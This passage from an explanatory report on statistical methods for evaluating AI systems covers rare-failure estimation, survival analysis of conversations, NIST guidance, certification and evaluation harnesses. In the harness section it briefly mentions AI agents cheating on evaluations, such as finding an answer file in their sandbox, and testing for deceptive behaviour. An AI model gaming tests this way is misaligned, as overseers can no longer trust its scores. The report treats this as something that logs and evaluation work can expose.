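Now the testers draw half of the 10,000 inputs from the difficult group and see about 500 failures. The group makes up 1% of all inputs but 50% of the sample, so each failure has a weight of 0.02. The estimate is 500 × 0.02 / 10,000, or 0.1% again, but the standard error is only 4.4% of the estimate. Random sampling would need about 50 times as many inputs to be as precise.

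Testers don't know the difficult group in advance, so Kim and colleagues search for it with the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw a batch of inputs at random and find the failures.
2. For each changeable part of the problem, such as the name or the fraction, calculate how often each value appears among the failures, using the weights.
3. Move the probability of drawing each value a tenth of the way towards that share. Values that are common among the failures become more likely in the next batch.
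4. Repeat for ten rounds, then mix in some ordinary random draws so that no input becomes impossible to select.
5. Estimate the failure rate and its confidence interval from the weighted results.

The method requires a known probability for every input and a reliable way to mark each answer. It also treats the parts of the problem as independent. That assumption works well if one fraction causes most of the failures, but less well if the model fails only on a particular combination of two numbers.

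#### What the researchers saved

Kim and colleagues tested three small models. For each input, they took a majority vote among several answers from the same model and counted a wrong or tied vote as a failure. They compared importance sampling with random sampling by the number of inputs each needed for an equally narrow 99% confidence interval. For each model, the table gives results for the vote with the most answers in their main comparison, where a tenth of the final draws were random.

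| Model | Answers per vote | Problems with enough failures | Reduction in inputs | Estimated failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16 | 8 | 1.2 to 17 times | 0.020% to 7.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 5 | 2.7 to 4.6 times | 0.017% to 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 16 | 4 | None to 156 times | 0.033% to 2.6% |

The 156-fold reduction in test inputs is exceptional, as the median of the 17 results is about 4.6-fold. The reductions were largest where failures were rare and concentrated in a few inputs, and small or absent where a model failed in many different ways. They are also measured in inputs, and a test with a vote of 16 needs 16 model answers for each input.

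The estimates can distinguish models that look equally good on an ordinary benchmark. On one problem, all three models succeeded more than 99.9% of the time with a vote of 16, but Qwen's failure rate was 0.061% and gpt-oss's was 0.025%.

None of the estimated failure rates was low enough to meet five nines (99.999% reliability). The lowest, 0.017%, is 17 failures in 100,000. For model and problem pairs with no observed failures, the researchers used an exact limit for zero events, similar to the rule of three. With a million draws, this gave an upper limit of about 0.5 failures in 100,000. But those draws reused about 100,000 inputs and a store of saved answers, so they provide less evidence than a million fresh trials.

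It is unclear how much the method would reduce the number of inputs needed at a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Kim and colleagues calculate that random sampling would need 10 million inputs to estimate such a rate with a standard error of 10%. A 4.6-fold reduction would bring this to about 2.2 million, and a 156-fold reduction to 64,000. But the search starts with a random round and needs failures from it to guide later rounds, and testers would need about 100,000 random inputs to expect even one failure.

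#### When the estimate misleads

The search can find one group of failures and miss another. If 20 other inputs in the example above also fail every time, the true rate rises from 0.1% to 0.12%. With half the sample drawn from the known group, there is a 36% chance that the sample includes none of those 20. The testers would then report about 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.09% to 0.11% that excludes the true rate.

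Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved that an estimate of failure probability can be far too low while its margin of error looks acceptable. They studied physical systems such as self-driving cars, and proposed estimating the probability of a region large enough to contain every failure. This gives a safe upper limit on the failure probability, but it relies on geometric assumptions that seem hard to justify for text.

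The estimate can also mislead if real users' inputs don't resemble the random draws. A tool might fail on 1 record in 10,000 across a hospital but on 1 in 100 in a department with an unusual way of writing notes. An attacker who finds inputs that cause failures can submit only those, which makes the average failure rate irrelevant.

Voting also makes the test differ from normal use. On one problem, Qwen's failure rate fell from 0.18% with a vote of four to 0.02% with a vote of 16. A product that answers only once would probably fail more often. Kim and colleagues expect their method to work less well without voting, because occasional random errors are harder to predict.

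Even an incomplete search can help a developer, who can use the inputs it finds as test cases, train the model on them, or add a safeguard.

### Conversations that fail after several turns

So far, each trial has ended with one answer. A patient may ask a medical chatbot ten questions in a row, and the chatbot may start well but later contradict itself. If it had a 2% chance of failing at each turn, about a third of conversations would fail within 20 turns.

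The share of conversations that fail does not show when they failed. It is also hard to calculate if some conversations end early, because nobody knows whether they would have failed later. Medical researchers use survival analysis to handle the same problem when patients leave a study.

Let *T* be the turn at which a conversation first fails. The survival function *S*(*t*) is the probability that it gets past turn *t* without failing. The hazard *h*(*t*) is the probability that it fails at turn *t*, given that it hasn't failed before:

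$$S(t)=\Pr(T>t),\qquad h(t)=\Pr(T=t\mid T\ge t)$$

To get past turn *t*, a conversation must avoid failure at every turn up to then, so

$$S(t)=\prod_{u=1}^{t}\bigl(1-h(u)\bigr)$$

A conversation that stops before it fails is censored. The Kaplan-Meier method counts a censored conversation among those still running until it stops. At each turn, the method estimates the hazard by dividing the number of failures at that turn by the number of conversations still running.

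In an example with ten conversations of up to eight turns each, one fails at turn 2, two fail at turn 4, one is cut off after a successful turn 5, and one fails at turn 6. The other five complete all eight turns.

| Turn | Still running | Failures | Cut off | Hazard | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1/10 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 2/9 | 0.90 × 7/9 = 0.70 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
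| 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 0.70 × 5/6 = 0.58 |

The estimated chance of getting past turn 6 is 58%. Counting the interrupted conversation as a success would give 60%, and leaving it out would give 56%. The differences are small here but grow when many users leave early.

Ten conversations are far too few for a firm conclusion. The 58% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points by the usual formula for Kaplan-Meier estimates. The method also assumes that conversations end early for reasons unrelated to the risk of failure. If users leave because the answers are getting worse, the estimate will be too optimistic.

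#### Nine models under pressure

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applied survival analysis to chatbots whose users keep challenging a correct answer. NIST's award to AIMSEC helped fund the work. The data came from a benchmark with 700 questions in 39 subjects, from elementary to professional level. After each question, the model received up to eight follow-up messages designed to make it change its answer.

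Li and colleagues kept only the conversations in which the first answer was correct. They counted a conversation as failed at the first turn that contradicted that answer, and as censored if it lasted all eight turns without a contradiction. They collected 36,951 turns from nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. Much newer models have since replaced these, so the method is of more lasting interest than the failure rates.

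The team wanted to know which conversations fail sooner. They represented each message's meaning as a list of numbers and measured "drift" as the distance between two messages' lists. They then compared three ways to relate drift, subject, difficulty and model to the time of failure.

A Cox model multiplies a baseline hazard by a factor that depends on the features of the conversation:

$$h(t\mid X)=h_0(t)\,e^{\beta X}$$

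If the factor for a feature is 2, that feature doubles the risk at every turn. In an accelerated failure time model, a feature instead stretches or shrinks the time until failure. An acceleration factor of 0.5 means a conversation typically lasts half as long. The third method, a random survival forest, averages many decision trees and doesn't assume a particular formula.

Given two conversations held back for testing, the best accelerated models correctly predicted which would fail first about 87% of the time, compared with 86% to 87% for the Cox models, 85% for the forest and 50% for guessing. The methods differed more in how well their predicted probabilities matched the outcomes. On a measure of squared error, where lower is better, the accelerated models scored about 0.18 and the Cox models 0.34.

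The scoring may explain some of that gap. One of the accelerated models had an error of 0.000 at turn 8, which seems implausible because it would mean perfect prediction. Li and colleagues also found that the effect of drift changed from turn to turn, which violates the Cox model's assumption that the effect stays constant.

An abrupt change from one message to the next was the strongest predictor of failure. For GPT-4o, a one-unit increase in this drift multiplied the hazard of failure by about 4.7 in the Cox model and cut the time to failure by about 85% in the accelerated failure time model.

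Total drift over the conversation seemed to have the opposite effect, lengthening the time to failure by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6. Li and colleagues conclude that models adapt to gradual change. But longer conversations have more time to accumulate drift, so long survival may cause the high total. Li and colleagues also define their high-risk group as the quarter of conversations with the most total drift, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect. Half of that group had failed by about turn 4, while the typical low-risk conversation lasted close to the eight-turn limit.

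#### A warning before the failure

A developer could use such a model to warn of trouble during a conversation. The probability that a conversation which has survived to turn *t* will fail within the next two turns is

$$1-\frac{S(t+2)}{S(t)}$$

In the ten-conversation example, this risk after turn 4 is 1 − 0.583/0.70, or 17%. Li and colleagues tested a monitor that raised an alert whenever the estimated risk passed a threshold. They used 140 recorded conversations, of which 88 failed. The monitor warned before 76% of the failures, typically two turns ahead, and raised a false alarm in 19% of the conversations that didn't fail. A simpler monitor that used only a drift threshold caught 62% of the failures and raised a false alarm in 32% of the other conversations.

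With 88 failures, the 95% interval around the 76% runs from about 67% to 85%. The bigger problem is that most test conversations failed, because each follow-up was meant to cause a failure. If only 5% of a hospital's conversations failed and the monitor worked equally well, 1,000 conversations would produce 38 correct alerts and about 180 false ones. Staff might soon start to ignore the alerts. Li and colleagues did not test whether a warning helps anyone prevent a failure.

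Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung applied the same statistics to AI agents in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*. They used Kaplan-Meier curves for 84,540 runs in which an agent could take a reward immediately or keep waiting for up to 20 steps, and they counted taking the reward as the "failure". A hospital could instead measure when a chatbot first forgets an allergy that the patient mentioned earlier.

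### The questions on the test and the questions in use

The margin of error depends on what the result is supposed to describe, whether a tester wants to count failures or predict them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities that are often confused in a single score. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider class of questions from which they might have come.

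Suppose an AI tool is tested many times on the same 50 patient records, and it always summarises the same 40 correctly and fails on the other 10. Its benchmark accuracy is 80% with almost no uncertainty, because another run would give the same result. But a different set of 50 records might have included more difficult cases, so the 95% interval for generalized accuracy is wider, from about 69% to 91%.

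A hospital usually needs to know a tool's generalized accuracy because it will use the tool on future patients. A developer checking whether an update has broken anything on a fixed set of cases may need only benchmark accuracy. The choice can affect which model seems better. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

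AI 800-3 advises evaluators to state which quantity they are estimating, choose a statistical model that fits it and disclose the assumptions. The usual formula, applied to average scores, gives an interval that is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

#### A model of the models

For generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues demonstrate an established technique that AI evaluators seldom use, the generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the chance *p*<sub>*ij*</sub> that AI model *i* answers question *j* correctly depends on the model's ability *θ*<sub>*i*</sub> and the question's easiness *b*<sub>*j*</sub>:

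$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\theta_i+b_j,\qquad b_j\sim N(0,\tau^2)$$

An AI model with an ability of 1.4 has an 80% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, where the easiness *b* is 0. On a harder question, where *b* is −1.4, its chance is 50%. The last part of the formula is the assumption that easiness follows a bell curve with variance *τ*², which lets the evaluator predict results on new questions of the same kind.

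Keller and colleagues tried the technique on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. Its accuracy estimates were similar to those from simpler methods, but often had narrower intervals. The gain in precision depends on extra assumptions, which an evaluator can partly check against the data.

The technique can also show why a model gets things wrong. A set of models scored about 83% on each of two groups of tasks, reading simple tables and judging logical arguments. The models were fairly consistent on each table question but found some much harder than others. The argument questions were more alike in difficulty, but the models were less consistent on each one. A tester would therefore learn more from repeating the argument questions.

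Difficulty estimates can also point to faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the AI models. The questions that are hard for models may differ from those that are hard for people, or the labels may be wrong.

Estimates of generalized accuracy still depend on the test questions resembling a random sample from some larger set, which is doubtful for benchmarks built from data that was easy to obtain. For example, a mixed model fitted to internal medicine records can estimate performance on other internal medicine records, but it can't correct for the lack of emergency patients in the data.

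### Precision and the wrong property

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* points out that a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable but wrong. Taking more readings will only repeat the error. Similarly, a hospital that finds no hallucinations in 300,000 summaries still doesn't know how often summaries omit information.

The study of conversations under pressure has a similar limit. Li and colleagues kept only conversations that began with a correct answer, so a chatbot that never changed its answer would have a perfect survival curve. That chatbot would also not correct its mistakes, which could be dangerous for a patient who noticed one.

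Better statistics can make a poor test more persuasive. Using four times as many medical exam questions would have halved the width of the confidence interval around GPT-4's exam score, but it would not have shown how much worse the model did on real patient cases.

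## Guidelines, standards and government purchasing

A better way to calculate a margin of error won't help a hospital unless vendors use it, and many vendors won't until a customer or regulator asks them to. Research can inform a guideline, which is official advice, and then a standard, which experts from many organisations have agreed on. A buyer, certifier or regulator can then ask companies to show that they follow the standard.

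### From a research paper to a condition of sale

The advice to report a margin of error with every score, and to widen it when test cases are related, could be dropped at any step between research and practice.

| Step | Who decides | How long it can take | How the advice could get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | NIST staff, often after public comment | About ten months from the last workshop to the final report, for NIST's report on monitoring | Staff keep the margin of error but drop the adjustment for related cases as too technical |
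| Draft standard | NIST staff, after several rounds of comment | Nearly 17 months from the start of NIST's "zero drafts" project to its first full draft | Staff judge the method too new to standardise |
| Standard | Members of a standards body | Typically about three years at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | Members who disagree settle on vaguer wording |
| Demand | A buyer, certifier or regulator | As little as one purchase | The buyer asks for "test results" and accepts a bare score |

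A single word in a standard can determine whether a practice is required. In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A certifier checks whether a vendor meets the requirements, so a vendor could ignore a recommendation to report margins of error and still be certified.

Regulators can give a voluntary standard legal weight. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a system built to an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

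The steps don't have to happen in this order. A hospital could copy a test from a research paper straight into a contract. Guidelines also influence each other before they are final. In July, NAAIMES (2026), the international network of AI testing bodies whose directors met in San Diego, published a best-practice document. It refers evaluators of AI agents to a NIST text released as a draft in January.

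### NIST's guidelines on evaluation

That text is NIST AI 800-2, which covers benchmark evaluations that a computer runs and scores. CAISI wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or check AI systems. It has three parts:

1. Define the objective and select benchmarks. A hospital worried about omissions would reject a benchmark of medical exam questions at this point.
2. Implement and run the evaluation.
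3. Analyse and report the results.

NIST describes the practices as preliminary. It says that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective but may suit organisations that are short of time, expertise or money. Because the practices draw partly on CAISI's work with leading US AI organisations on frontier models, some may not fit a hospital that is testing one summary tool.

The comment period ended on 31 March 2026, and no final version appears to have followed. CAISI said it didn't plan to publish the comments, so readers of a final version may be unable to tell who asked for a change or which objections CAISI rejected.

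CAISI expected to write further guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. One of these, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), came out as a draft on 24 November and is open for comment until 22 February. Uplift is the help that an AI model gives people beyond what they could already do, for example in making a dangerous chemical. NIST's statistical guidance, AI 800-3, is a finished report.

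#### Monitoring after deployment

AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), is also final, but it mostly describes problems that researchers still have to solve. CAISI held three workshops for the report in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. The participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments into themes, and the team classified extracts from the papers in the same way.

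The result is a set of six monitoring categories. The examples in the last column apply them to the hospital's summary tool.

| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Omissions per 100 summaries, month by month |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Time to produce a summary during a busy night shift |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Whether doctors can trace a statement to the original note |
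| Security | Does it resist attacks and misuse? | Whether text hidden in a scanned letter can change the summary |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Whether patient data stays where the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether doctors spend the time saved with patients |

A hospital could use the list to find gaps in its monitoring, such as security. It would not learn how many summaries to check each month, because Rao and colleagues treat how often to monitor as an open question. They also found that organisations share too little information about incidents, and that practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods.

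NIST returned to the subject of incidents in May 2026 with a workshop of more than 400 participants, and published the findings in November. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of NIST's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents among its future work. About a year and a half after CAISI's workshops, practitioners had two reports on what was missing but were still waiting for some of the guidance.

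Staff turnover may be one reason for slow progress. Four of the eight people who wrote AI 800-4 had left NIST by the time it came out. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. The same report said that six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. If the report is right, NIST may no longer be the only body making decisions about the centre's guidelines.

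### Planning a test with TEVV-Athlon

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced NIST AI 200-2, a method for designing an assessment to suit one organisation. It was released as a draft in August, with comments due by 6 October. The AI system goes through several "Events", somewhat as an athlete does in a decathlon. These Events and a set of "Tools" produce data on "Blocks", which relate to what the organisation wants to measure.

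Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the framework's four stages. A hospital might go through them like this:

1. **Articulate and organise.** The hospital wants emergency doctors to spend less time reading records without missing important facts. It decides that it needs to know about omissions and reading time, and that it will accept omissions in at most 20% of summaries.
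2. **Define and construct.** The staff define an important fact and choose two Events. In one, the tool summarises 300 past records. In the other, doctors use it for a month. The Tools are a scoring guide for the summaries and a timer for the doctors.
3. **Apply and measure.** The staff run both Events. In the first, 45 of the 300 summaries (15%) leave out an important fact, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 19%. In the second, doctors spend less time on each record.
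4. **Synthesise and interrogate.** The tool seems to have passed, but the staff look at where the omissions occurred. They find them in 20 of the 50 summaries of very long records (40%) and in 25 of the other 250 (10%). The hospital decides to use the tool only for shorter records.

A buyer who stopped after the third stage would have approved the tool for the patients it served worst. The staff should still check the pattern on new records, because comparing enough groups will turn up some differences by chance.

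Marks, a consultant on technology risk, likes the draft because it has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. The draft also warns about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being useful once people make it their target. Marks expects organisations to turn the framework into a checklist anyway, since auditors want evidence and executives want simple results. A hospital could fill in a form for all four stages without learning whether the tool is safe.

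Some standardisation would help buyers. If ten hospitals each design their own assessment, a vendor may have to complete all ten, and nobody can compare the results. Hospitals could agree on a shared definition of an omission and still set their own limits on how many they accept.

### Zero drafts: writing the first text of a standard

Standards bodies need many experts to agree, which takes time, and many people affected by AI don't take part. NIST's zero drafts project, which began in March 2025, tries to fix both problems by consulting widely before formal negotiations start. According to Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, NIST collects suggestions by email, at listening sessions that other organisations host, and through a working group on AI standards and its AI Consortium.

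NIST asks for views before choosing a topic, publishes an outline or concept paper, and then writes and revises a full draft. It submits the draft to a standards body as a proposal, after which it has no control over the outcome. The body can decline the proposal, and NIST expects that an accepted draft will probably still change.

NIST offered four topics and chose two for the pilot. The two drafts have moved at different speeds.

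| Draft | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | What developers should publish about their datasets and models | Full draft in July 2026, with comments due by 16 September |
| TEVV | How organisations should plan tests and other checks | Outline, with comments due by September 2025 and no full draft as of 30 July 2026 |

NIST has not announced that either draft has reached a standards body. The documentation draft is closer, because NIST says its next revision may be the last.

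The documentation draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), contains templates that let readers compare datasets and models. ANSI notes in *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) that these could be most useful to organisations too small to develop their own. A hospital could use a completed template to check whether a model's training data included records like its own patients'.

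NIST considered covering whole AI systems in the draft, but its *Extended Outline* (2025) proposed limiting it to datasets and models. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that many of AI's most serious risks come from the way a system's parts interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. In a tool that summarises medical notes, for instance, one program may choose which notes the language model sees. If that program leaves out the allergy list, the summary will omit the allergies however good the model is, and the model's documentation won't show the problem.

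A narrow scope makes agreement easier, and NIST wants drafts on subjects that are ready for standardisation. The group accepted that system documentation was still an emerging field and asked NIST to say that it would cover the subject later.

The documentation draft is also guidance on what developers "should or could" include. A certifier will have little to check unless a standards body turns some of that guidance into requirements.

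Publishing a standard sooner doesn't ensure that anyone benefits from it. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) gave NIST a way to check whether anyone does. GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* describes the approach as a "theory of change". This means setting out in advance how an activity should lead to its goal, so that researchers can check each step. For the documentation draft, researchers might count how many developers use the templates, then ask buyers whether the completed templates changed a decision.

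### Carnegie Mellon's part in NIST's guidelines

CMU AIMSEC lists the university's work on NIST's red-teaming guidelines under April 2024, five months before NIST announced the centre's award, so the work can't have resulted from it. The news item is too brief to show which advice came from the university.

There is less evidence that AIMSEC's own research has shaped the newer documents. All eight people who wrote AI 800-4 worked at NIST, and the acknowledgements name nobody from Carnegie Mellon. University staff may have been among the 200 outside experts at the workshops. Dunietz, who co-wrote the documentation draft, leads NIST's group on AI standards and guidelines.

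The clearest personal link is Kristen Greene of NIST, who reviewed AI 800-4 before publication and co-wrote with Carnegie Mellon researchers the paper on test scenarios for banks. People who work on both research and guidelines can bring ideas from the research into a guideline without citing it, which makes the centre's influence hard to trace.

Timing may explain part of the gap. AIMSEC's papers on bank scenarios and rare failures date from 2026, while NIST must have written most of AI 800-2 and AI 800-4 in 2025. The final versions of AI 800-2 and TEVV-Athlon will be a fairer test. A citation in either would show that NIST's staff knew of the research, but a recommendation to use one of the centre's methods, such as its way of estimating rare failures, would be much stronger evidence of influence.

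### Purchasing as a source of pressure

A vendor can ignore voluntary guidance without penalty, but it loses the sale if it skips a test that a large customer requires before buying. The US government is a very large customer, and it buys partly through the General Services Administration (GSA).

In March 2026, GSA and CAISI agreed to work together on evaluating AI before agencies use it. The agreement supports USAi, GSA's secure AI platform for federal employees. According to GSA, CAISI will supply tools and advice on methods, help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks, and help it test AI in real federal work. The two will also write guidelines and checklists that other agencies can use.

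An agency buying a tool that summarises benefit claims, for example, might use such a checklist to ask each vendor to run its tool on the same 300 claims and report the omissions with a margin of error. The agency could reject any vendor that refused. Vendors that did the work would have a reason to use the results with other customers, including hospitals, so the method could spread without a law or a finished standard.

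Shared checklists would also keep agencies from duplicating work, but a poor test would lead many of them to make the same mistake and vendors to improve their products in the wrong way.

The agreement's effects so far are unclear. It will matter when an agency puts a test into a contract and enforces it. In its announcement, GSA promised the guidelines and checklists but gave no dates, and it did not commit any agency to reject a tool that performs badly. NIST lists GSA among CAISI's partners under memorandums of understanding, so the agreement probably binds neither side.

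Federal rules already create some demand for methods that aren't ready. Rao and colleagues note that a White House memorandum on federal use of AI refers to continuous monitoring requirements for agencies. They also write that best practices for monitoring are only beginning to develop, so an agency may comply by monitoring whatever is easiest to count.

### Assurance and certification in the UK

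The UK has put more emphasis on a market in which private firms check AI systems for others. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which funds the NPL centre, published its plans in the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025). The roadmap counts more than 520 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. It says this contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the UK removes barriers to using AI.

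That would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years, so the prediction is better read as an ambition. The figure also covers more than independent testing. Firms that specialise in third-party assurance are a relatively small part of the market and, according to DSIT, face many barriers. DSIT used the roadmap to explore ways to support a high-quality market.

A hospital that hires a firm to test a summary tool may find it hard to tell a good test from a bad one. Without some trusted sign of quality, it may choose the cheapest firm, and careful firms will struggle to charge for their extra work. NPL's contract includes help for assurance firms, so the centre could give them sound methods. The government that published the roadmap has since left office, but the contract runs until 2030.

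The AI Standards Hub helps people find standards and take part in writing them. Its partners are the Alan Turing Institute, NPL and BSI, the UK's national standards body. NPL's *Shaping global standards for AI* describes four areas of work: a searchable collection of published and planned standards, events and online collaboration, training, and research on standards policy. A small hospital supplier could use the collection to find out which standards apply to its product, but it would have to get a certificate elsewhere because the four areas don't include certifying products.

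BSI launched certification schemes for AI in October 2026. What a buyer can learn from a certificate depends on what the certifier examined. The existing international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. A vendor can meet it by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and correcting problems, and still sell a tool that leaves too much out of its summaries of patient records. A hospital would learn more about omissions from a certificate for the tool itself, if the certifier had tested it on suitable records and the vendor hadn't changed the model since.

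BSI publishes standards and sells certification, so it has a commercial interest in standards that companies can be certified against. This could be useful, because vague standards are hard to check. It could also lead BSI to favour requirements that an auditor can verify from documents over those that need an expensive test.

### Do standards age too quickly?

AI products can change several times while a committee writes one standard. If a standard specified the test questions, developers could train their models on them, and the scores would soon mean little.

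Scale AI, which builds tests for companies and governments, worked with CAISI on DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Max Fenkell, an executive at Scale, told FedScoop in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the test better than the skill. Scale therefore kept the data from the public. The benchmark came out 20 months after the two announced their partnership. By then the best of about 30 models answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly, so the benchmark may be less useful for comparing better models.

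The usual reply is that a standard can set the procedure without specifying the test items. NIST takes this approach in its TEVV draft, which will give organisations a general framework rather than focus on specific methods. NIST says the draft should fit with current and future international standards on AI testing, which can be more detailed.

For the summary tool, a standard might require the tester to draw at least 300 recent records at random, withhold them from the vendor, have two clinicians score the summaries, and report the omission rate with a margin of error. These requirements still apply when the vendor releases a new model, and the tester repeats the test with new records.

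This reply is convincing for test questions, but a procedure can be too general to determine what testers measure. If the only guidance in a standard is that testers should choose measures suited to their objectives, one vendor can count omissions, another can count spelling mistakes, and both can say they followed it. The standard has to be specific enough to rule out counting spelling mistakes. That may require separate standards for fields such as health care, where experts can agree on what matters.

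Procedures can also become outdated when a new kind of AI arrives. The NAAIMES document on best practice leaves out tests of AI agents because they raise extra questions, such as which tools the agent may use and how to isolate it from real systems during the test. A procedure for checking written summaries would not cover how to test an agent that also orders blood tests. ISO can go up to five years between reviews of a standard, so a hospital buying such an agent may have to put its own requirements in the contract.

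## Shared software, test facilities and training

A hospital that writes its own test into a contract needs software to run it, a safe place to try the system and staff who understand the results. Centres can supply some of each without waiting for a standards committee.

### What an evaluation harness does

An evaluation harness is software that runs a test on an AI system and records what happened. Without one, a tester has to write code to send each question to the model, collect the answer and mark it, then rewrite much of that code for the next model. A harness keeps the test separate from the model, so the tester can change either one without changing the other.

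For the hospital's omission test, a harness would work roughly like this:

1. The tester defines a task, which consists of 300 patient records, an instruction to summarise each one and a rule for scoring the summaries.
2. The tester names a model and fixes its settings, such as the maximum length of an answer.
3. The harness sends the model each record with the instruction and stores the summary. If the system is an agent that can run programs, the harness also starts a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep those programs away from real systems.
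4. A scorer marks each summary. The scorer can be a fixed rule, another language model or a clinician.
5. The harness calculates the omission rate, ideally with a margin of error.
6. It saves a log of every prompt, summary and mark, with the settings and software versions.

The log lets other people investigate a surprising score. If 40 summaries omit the patient's allergies, the tool may have ignored them, or the harness may have cut off long records before they reached the model. Logs can also expose cheating. According to NIST, CAISI has published research on how AI agents try to cheat on standard evaluations. If an agent found the answer file in its sandbox, it would score very well, and only the log would show why.

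Small choices in how a test is set up can change a model's score. A scorer for multiple-choice questions might accept the letter "B" but mark "The answer is B" as wrong. A model that gets 80% of the questions right, but answers in a full sentence a tenth of the time, would then score about 72%. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, which draws on three years of evaluation work, lists sensitivity to the set-up among the main problems in the field. It presents one of the older shared tools, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, as a way to make results reproducible.

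Two laboratories that use the same harness, task and settings avoid many accidental differences. They also share any bugs in the harness, so an important result is more convincing if a second harness produces it too.

### MARS and the harnesses already in use

CMU AIMSEC's harness is called MARS (Model-Agnostic Rigorous Sandbox). "Model-agnostic" means it should work with models from different developers. AIMSEC presented it in September 2026 as an open-source environment for testing and measuring AI systems, along with its builders' views on how AI measurement is changing.

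Like MARS, the Inspect harness has sandboxes for agents and works with models from many developers, so neither feature sets MARS apart. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, released Inspect in May 2024, more than two years before MARS, and runs many of its own tests of frontier models on it. AISI has also helped CAISI, the non-profit METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, to adopt Inspect's sandboxes for their own tests. MARS was only about two months old in early December 2026, too new for a fair comparison of uptake.

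Testers who already use Inspect will need a reason to switch to MARS. One reason could be built-in support for methods from AIMSEC's own research, such as its way of estimating rare failures and its survival curves for long conversations. To use either method now, testers have to understand the paper and adapt the method. If MARS could run both on any task with a single command, it would offer something general harnesses usually lack. AIMSEC could also release the methods as additions to Inspect, which would be less visible for AIMSEC but might reach more users.

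"Open source" normally means that anyone may use, change and share the code, but the conditions vary by licence. Some licences let a company build the code into a proprietary product, while others require anyone who distributes a changed version to publish the changes. A vendor should check the MARS licence before building the software into its own testing.

Maintaining shared software is harder than releasing it. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe eight months of maintaining a collection of more than 70 evaluations that volunteers had written for Inspect. They organised contributors into managed groups, developed statistical methods for deciding how often to repeat a test, and set up quality checks so that others could reproduce the results. They concluded that AI evaluations need more specialised infrastructure, statistics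 and coordination than ordinary software does.

For MARS, the equivalent work would include updating the code when a developer changes how its model receives requests, and checking that a volunteer's version of a benchmark gives the same scores as the original. A university can find this work hard to staff because students leave and professors get more credit for new papers than for fixing bugs in other people's code.

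### The Pentagon's harness, two years earlier

A team at Virginia Tech designed an AI test harness for the US Department of Defense office that oversees operational testing of weapons (Freeman, Adams and colleagues, 2024, *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness*). The office wanted a tool that would speed up research on testing methods, inform its policies and help train testers.

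The design connects an AI model, a set of test data and testing software. Users can supply all three themselves, and the model can stay on its owner's computers and answer requests from there. The team set seven requirements. The harness should:

- communicate with programs in several common languages;
- read common file formats and databases;
- split data into subsets and draw samples;
- send test cases to a model and receive its answers;
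- calculate standard measures of performance;
- work with a user's own testing software;
- have a dashboard for running tests and showing results.

The prototype was much simpler. It could load a model and a dataset in one widely used format, PyTorch, and score the model with standard measures.

#### Finding gaps in the test data

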